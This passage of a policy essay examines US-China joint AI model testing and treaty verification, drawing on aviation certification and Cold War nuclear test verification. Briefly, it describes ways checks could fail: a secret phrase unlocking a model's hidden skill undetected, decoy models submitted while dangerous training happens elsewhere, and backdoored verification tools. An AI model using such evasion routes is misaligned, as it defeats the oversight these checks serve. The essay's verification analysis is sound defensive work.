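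A separate Chinese standard on machine learning is closer to what joint testing would need. It calls for testers to attack AI systems with several levels of access, from only sending queries to fully controlling the model's internals.

The comparison is now partly out of date because much of its American evidence comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. China's safety framework has since added detail on biological misuse and loss of control, so the two countries' lists of dangers are now more similar. Their formal requirements are still very different.

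| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary access before release | Compulsory filing for many public services |
| Main subject | Advanced hacking skills | Content, with some attention to misuse |
| Who tests | Security agencies and CAISI | The developer or an assessor it hires, with official review |
| Pass mark | None; a secret benchmark decides which models are covered | Published, including 90% acceptable answers on one test |

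The secret American benchmark would prevent the two countries from accepting each other's evaluations as they do for aircraft. The FAA publishes its rules, so a Chinese inspector can check an aircraft against them, but a Chinese laboratory can't check an AI model against a benchmark it isn't allowed to see. The two countries would need a separate set of shared tests, and neither government would have to reveal its secret ones.

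### Where the comparison breaks down

Mutual recognition also requires an official decision that the other country can accept. The aviation treaty could name one regulator for each country, and the American one, the FAA, issues certificates and can ground aircraft. CAISI issues no licence that China could accept. Beijing clears AI services for release, but not through the laboratories that are best at testing for dangerous capabilities.

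AI models also change too fast for aviation's timetable. Streamlined validation, which involves no technical review, can take 35 working days, or seven weeks. Moonshot launched a successor to Kimi K3 after three months, so a seven-week validation would have taken up more than half of K3's time as the company's best model.

Small changes are also harder to judge in AI models than in aircraft. An airliner has a fixed design, and regulators can usually tell whether a new part affects safety. But giving a model new tools can make it much better at hacking without changing its weights, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Accepting minor changes automatically works well for aircraft parts, but it would be dangerous for AI.

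Companies also stand to make less money from recognition of AI evaluations than from recognition of aircraft certificates. Comac wants Western certificates because they help it sell aircraft, even outside the West. An executive at the group that owns Malaysia Airlines said the C919 would have more opportunities with a Western certificate (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*). Boeing, in turn, sells aircraft in China. The two countries' aviation regulators normally validate a design only if someone can show market interest.

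American AI developers have no official sales in China to protect, so the best commercial argument for mutual acceptance may be sales in other countries. A bank in Malaysia might prefer a model that both American and Chinese laboratories had tested, much as the country's national airline would prefer an aircraft with Western approval.

### What AI testers could borrow first

Shadow testing is the easiest part to borrow, because it doesn't commit either government to accepting the other's results. CAISI staff could watch the Shanghai AI Laboratory test an older open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 on published hacking tasks, then rerun a random sample of the tasks. A Chinese team would do the same with CAISI. Neither side would need access to a closed model or the other's secret questions. Each team would also see how the other sets up its tests, which might explain why their scores sometimes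 differ.

They should write down beforehand what a successful trial would lead to. Comac hoped the shadow programme would lead to an American certificate, while the FAA said it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 that way. For AI, it would be enough to promise that the two laboratories will move on to a newer model if the reruns agree closely.

The two countries could also copy the FAA's list of subjects on which it wanted more confidence. CAISI might accept Chinese scores on general knowledge after checking the settings, rerun all hacking tests, and leave biology off the agenda. The Chinese side would have its own list. A subject might come off a list after ten reruns in a row came within five percentage points of the original scores (these numbers are invented). Trust could then grow one subject at a time, and a bad result on hacking wouldn't have to end cooperation on the others.

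Laboratories could also adopt the rule about announcing changes. If CAISI replaced its testing software or changed how it scores a task, it would tell its Chinese partner before the next comparison. Sixty days' notice of withdrawal would give a test already under way time to finish, since it is twice the 30 days of access before release in the American order. Neither rule could stop a government determined to break off contact, but they would make a sudden exit an obvious breach.

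Full acceptance should come last, if at all, with the possible exception of warnings. Dangerous results are easier to confirm than reassuring ones, and acting on a false warning usually delays a release by a few weeks, so the two governments could agree to take each other's warnings seriously long before they accept each other's clearances. A rival might still raise a false alarm to hold back a competitor's launch, so a warning should require the home country's testers to rerun the test immediately, but should not automatically stop the release. The foreign team would have to give the developer enough detail to repeat the result.

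## Would joint tests prepare the ground for verifying a future agreement?

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit dangerous AI, each would have to check that the other was complying. Joint testing now could prepare them to do this by letting them try out methods, agree on definitions and get to know each other's experts. The best precedent is from 1988, when American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and a stalled treaty came into force two years later. Joint tests of AI models would probably teach some of the same skills, but they would leave out the hardest part of checking an AI treaty, which is finding undeclared models and training runs.

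### Turning a goal into a claim

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries would not need mutual trust, as long as each had enough confidence that the other was also holding back. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while leaving today's safe applications available.

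A promise to "develop AI safely" is too vague to check. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), 12 Chinese and Western researchers examine how to turn such goals into checkable claims. Amodo gives three examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*: that a group of computers is only running models, not training them; that the model on those computers passed certain tests; and that a training run is using agreed code and data.

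Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. For the claim that a data center is running a model that passed a test, they might work roughly like this:

- Oversight: inspectors visit the company, watch the test and question the staff.
- Proof: the company supplies cryptographic evidence that the model in use is the one that passed, without revealing its weights.
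- Infrastructure: the chips, or devices attached to them, record what the data center is running.

Joint testing would mostly give the two countries practice at oversight. Some Chinese experts are also interested in proof of safety. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for repeatable third-party tests and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

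Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, despite the risk of hidden backdoors. They draw on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could and could not achieve. Some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and practical arrangements will require further research, testing and work with officials and companies.

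### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could easily have monitored any of these limits. The Americans probably chose the highest because it would interfere least with their weapons programme.

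Both countries said they would respect the limit, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. Meanwhile, American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves they recorded outside the Soviet Union, using a formula of this kind:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B come from earlier explosions of known size. The correction was necessary because hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not. Without it, a Soviet test would look bigger than an American test of the same size. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a small error in magnitude multiplies the estimated yield. In 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska.

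The two countries had agreed to exchange the yields of some past tests, but only after they ratified the treaty. Those yields would have helped to settle the correction. Several US senators were unwilling to ratify the treaty because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

The US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complains that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid a confrontation, making tests that had appeared to be about 300 kilotons count as legal. Van der Vink and Paine respond that, with the best estimate of the correction, the results were consistent with every Soviet test being within the 150-kiloton limit. A few estimates were higher, but random error could explain them.

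### Measuring the same explosion

From 1983 the Reagan administration pushed for a second way of measuring Soviet tests, the hydrodynamic method. A bigger explosion sends a faster shock wave through the surrounding rock. The American version of the method, CORRTEX, measures that speed with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, equipment on the surface sends electrical pulses down it and times their return. The return times show how much cable is left, and therefore how fast the shock wave is moving.

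The figures below are from Lamb (1988), *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*. A factor-of-two uncertainty means that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

| | Seismic method | Hydrodynamic method |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Waves that travel through the Earth | The shock wave within meters of the bomb |
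| Access needed | None for stations abroad | About ten weeks at the rival's test site |
| Uncertainty for large Soviet tests | Factor of 2 by the official estimate; 1.5–1.6 with the best methods; 1.3 after calibration at the site | Expected factor of 1.3 |
| Can it find an unannounced test? | Yes, if the explosion is large | No |

The Soviet Union preferred the seismic method and wanted to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests. Lamb writes that in April 1987 it suggested experiments at both countries' test sites, although a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) credits an American initiative. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to hold a Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion in each country and both sides measuring both explosions.

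Twenty experts from each side visited the other's test site in January 1988. At the Moscow summit in May, the two governments signed an agreement of 105 single-spaced pages on how to conduct the experiment. The Soviet team couldn't drill the deep holes as accurately as the Americans required, so the United States flew in a drilling rig and crew. In June each country gave the other data on five of its own large tests, including seismic recordings, local geology and estimated yields.

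The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August. According to press reports that Lamb cites, experts expected a yield of about 140 kilotons. The American seismic network also measured about 140, but one hydrodynamic reading was slightly above 150 and another slightly above 160. If the true yield was 140 and the hydrodynamic method was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department said, the chance of two readings that high was about one in 300. The US Energy Department reportedly decided to check the yield with a third method, which analyses radioactive debris.

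The second explosion took place at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive. That claim was generous, since in the Kearsarge test the seismic method had apparently come closer to the expected yield.

Neither side had an independent figure for the yield of the other's explosion. The Soviet Union had suggested that each country bring its own bomb to the other's site, so that the visitors would know roughly what yield to expect. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb at its own site, and the two sides agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the same hole as the bomb as the true yield.

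### What the experiment achieved

On 1 June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new rules for checking the limit. The protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) lets each country use either method on the other's tests above 50 kilotons and inspect the site for tests above 35. The lower thresholds make cheating harder. To hide a 300-kiloton test, the Soviet Union would have had to muffle it in a huge cavity so that it looked like a test of about 35 kilotons. That would have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990).

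The committee also worried about spying, because the sensing cables could pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which would reveal details of the bomb's design. The protocol therefore required devices that would prevent this, and let the Americans examine all Soviet equipment and escort Soviet visitors at all times.

There is good evidence that the experiment and the exchange of data helped. By 1990, on-site measurements and better knowledge of Soviet geology had led American experts to lower their estimates of the yields of past Soviet tests, and the committee ruled out any major violation. The Senate consented to ratification unanimously that September.

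But the experiment also came out of better relations under Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real obstacle had been political, and that American opponents of further limits on testing had exaggerated the technical doubts. Their argument was not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic project with Soviet scientists. Still, Lamb notes that officials never explained why they needed a factor of 1.3, and calibrated seismic stations could have reached it anyway. American or Chinese officials who disliked an AI treaty could likewise keep demanding more accurate tests.

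The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion. Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment* reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered the chance to meet American nuclear physicists the experiment's main result. Contact between the two countries' scientists continued, and thousands later took part in joint work. Both governments marked the experiment's 30th anniversary in 2018 with "official silence", according to Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

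### A method without a treaty

In September 1996 Mikhailov, by then Russia's atomic energy minister, launched a second project, the Trilateral Initiative, with the US energy secretary and the head of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. Russia and the United States had plutonium from weapons they no longer needed. They wanted IAEA inspectors to be able to confirm what was in the storage containers, but an ordinary measurement would have revealed secrets about the design of their weapons.

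The solution was an information barrier, which lets an instrument measure something secret but show the inspector only an agreed answer. The steps were roughly these:

1. The host country puts a sealed container into a shielded measuring system.
2. The system analyses gamma rays to confirm that the container holds plutonium.
3. It checks the mix of plutonium isotopes to see whether the material is weapons-grade.
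4. It counts neutrons to check that there is more than an agreed minimum amount.
5. The inspector sees a yes or no for each test, and the detailed measurements stay inside.

Japan's atomic energy agency describes the gamma-ray tests (JAEA 2016). If the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms, the inspector would get the same result from a container with 3 kilograms as from one with 5. Secure enclaves apply a similar idea to AI tests.

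The host worries that the measuring instrument will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to give a pass every time. Both sides need to trust it, so American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on the instruments together from December 1997, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001). They demonstrated a prototype in the United States, and the three parties drafted a model agreement for inspections.

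Five years into the Trilateral Initiative, the American and Russian governments still had no legal commitment to use the verification methods it developed, according to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). New administrations in Washington and Moscow ended the project in 2002. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, reports the view that the project had shown inspectors could verify even classified material without learning its secrets. American and Chinese engineers could likewise produce a working method that neither government chooses to adopt.

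### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Two teams with perfect instruments would measure the same yield for an explosion, but a model has no single level of danger because its scores depend on elicitation. In the Kearsarge test, a third method, analysis of radioactive debris, could help to settle the disagreement over yield. Models have no equivalent of that debris.

Errors in yield estimates also differ from errors in AI test scores. If a bomb's yield is 150 kilotons, about half of unbiased estimates will be too high and half too low, so more measurements bring the average closer to the truth. Poor elicitation mostly pushes scores down, so averaging a careful team's score with a careless team's would make the result less accurate.

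Repeated cheating on a 150-kiloton limit for nuclear tests is also easier to catch. Lamb calculates that, with an uncertainty of a factor of two, a 300-kiloton explosion has one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the limit, and two such explosions have one chance in 1,600 of both passing. But a secret phrase that unlocks a model's hidden skill could go undetected in every test.

Unlike an explosion, a model can also change the day after a test, so the two sides would need a rule about which changes require retesting.

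The biggest difference is that a training run is easier to hide than a large nuclear explosion. Seismic stations around the world will detect a 150-kiloton explosion whether or not anyone announces it, but a training run gives off no comparable signal. Joint model tests would depend on the host's cooperation, as CORRTEX did, which worked only when the host announced a test and let the visitors drill a hole beside it. Joint tests could teach each government more about the models it is shown, but a country could submit a harmless model while training a dangerous one elsewhere.

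Even a limit agreed in good faith could cause a rush before it takes effect. The 1974 treaty's limit on the yield of nuclear tests did not take effect until March 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads and bombs with yields roughly two to seven times the limit. AI companies that knew a cap on training was coming might similarly start their biggest runs early.

### The case for checking computers instead

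People who want a treaty on AI training therefore concentrate on the computers. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are easier to find than a file of weights. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could probably verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some agreements could be verified with existing hardware, while others would require major investment.

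Visiting a data center would not be enough to verify an agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools. One solution is a device that records the traffic between servers. Inspectors can then rerun a random sample of the work on a machine they trust and see whether the results match.

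Suppose that 1% of a data center's work is secret training, and inspectors check 300 equal pieces of work at random (the numbers are invented). They would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of missing all of the training. The same arithmetic applies to 300 clean trials of a model, but here the data center's owner can't know which pieces the inspectors will choose. Inspectors can sample only the data centers they know about, so they would also need intelligence, records of chip sales and protection for whistleblowers to find others.

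These tools are at an early stage. Amodo, which builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the subject, is working on a pilot that reruns calculations from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has set up servers for a government-funded red team to attack, and the team will publish the failures as well as the successes.

Hardware checks can show how much computing power a company used, and perhaps which model it is running, but not whether the model is dangerous. Better training methods could also let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power than the treaty allows. Verifying Amodo's claim that a data center is running a model that passed certain tests therefore requires both hardware checks to identify the model and tests whose results both countries believe.

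### What would carry over

The Joint Verification Experiment shows how many rules the two sides would have to define in advance. Joint testing would give American and Chinese experts practice at writing such rules for AI, including what counts as a new version of a model and what happens when two scores differ. They would also learn how to handle a rival's equipment and limit what visitors can see, all without needing a plan for a treaty. Even MacCarthy and Schonander, who don't want the AI dialogue to become an arms negotiation, call the American and Soviet work on inspection techniques and satellite monitoring instructive.

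The people involved in joint tests might matter as much as the procedures. But they would need to include engineers who understand chips and data centers, and a hacking or biology test would not usually bring those engineers together. Some informal contacts already exist. China Focus describes a meeting between the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026.

If preparing for a treaty were the only aim, it would make more sense to start with joint research on verification. Bucknall and colleagues rate it less risky than joint evaluations, and it addresses hidden training more directly. But a government may be reluctant to fund tools for a treaty it doesn't want, whereas joint tests could produce useful warnings straight away.

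CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could test the same copy of GLM-5.2 and record its fingerprint. A third party would then secretly replace the model on some of their servers with an altered one, and each side would have to prove to the other that a server in its own country was running the copy they had tested. The engineers would learn whether their checks could catch a switch, and a failure would expose no secret model because the weights are already public.
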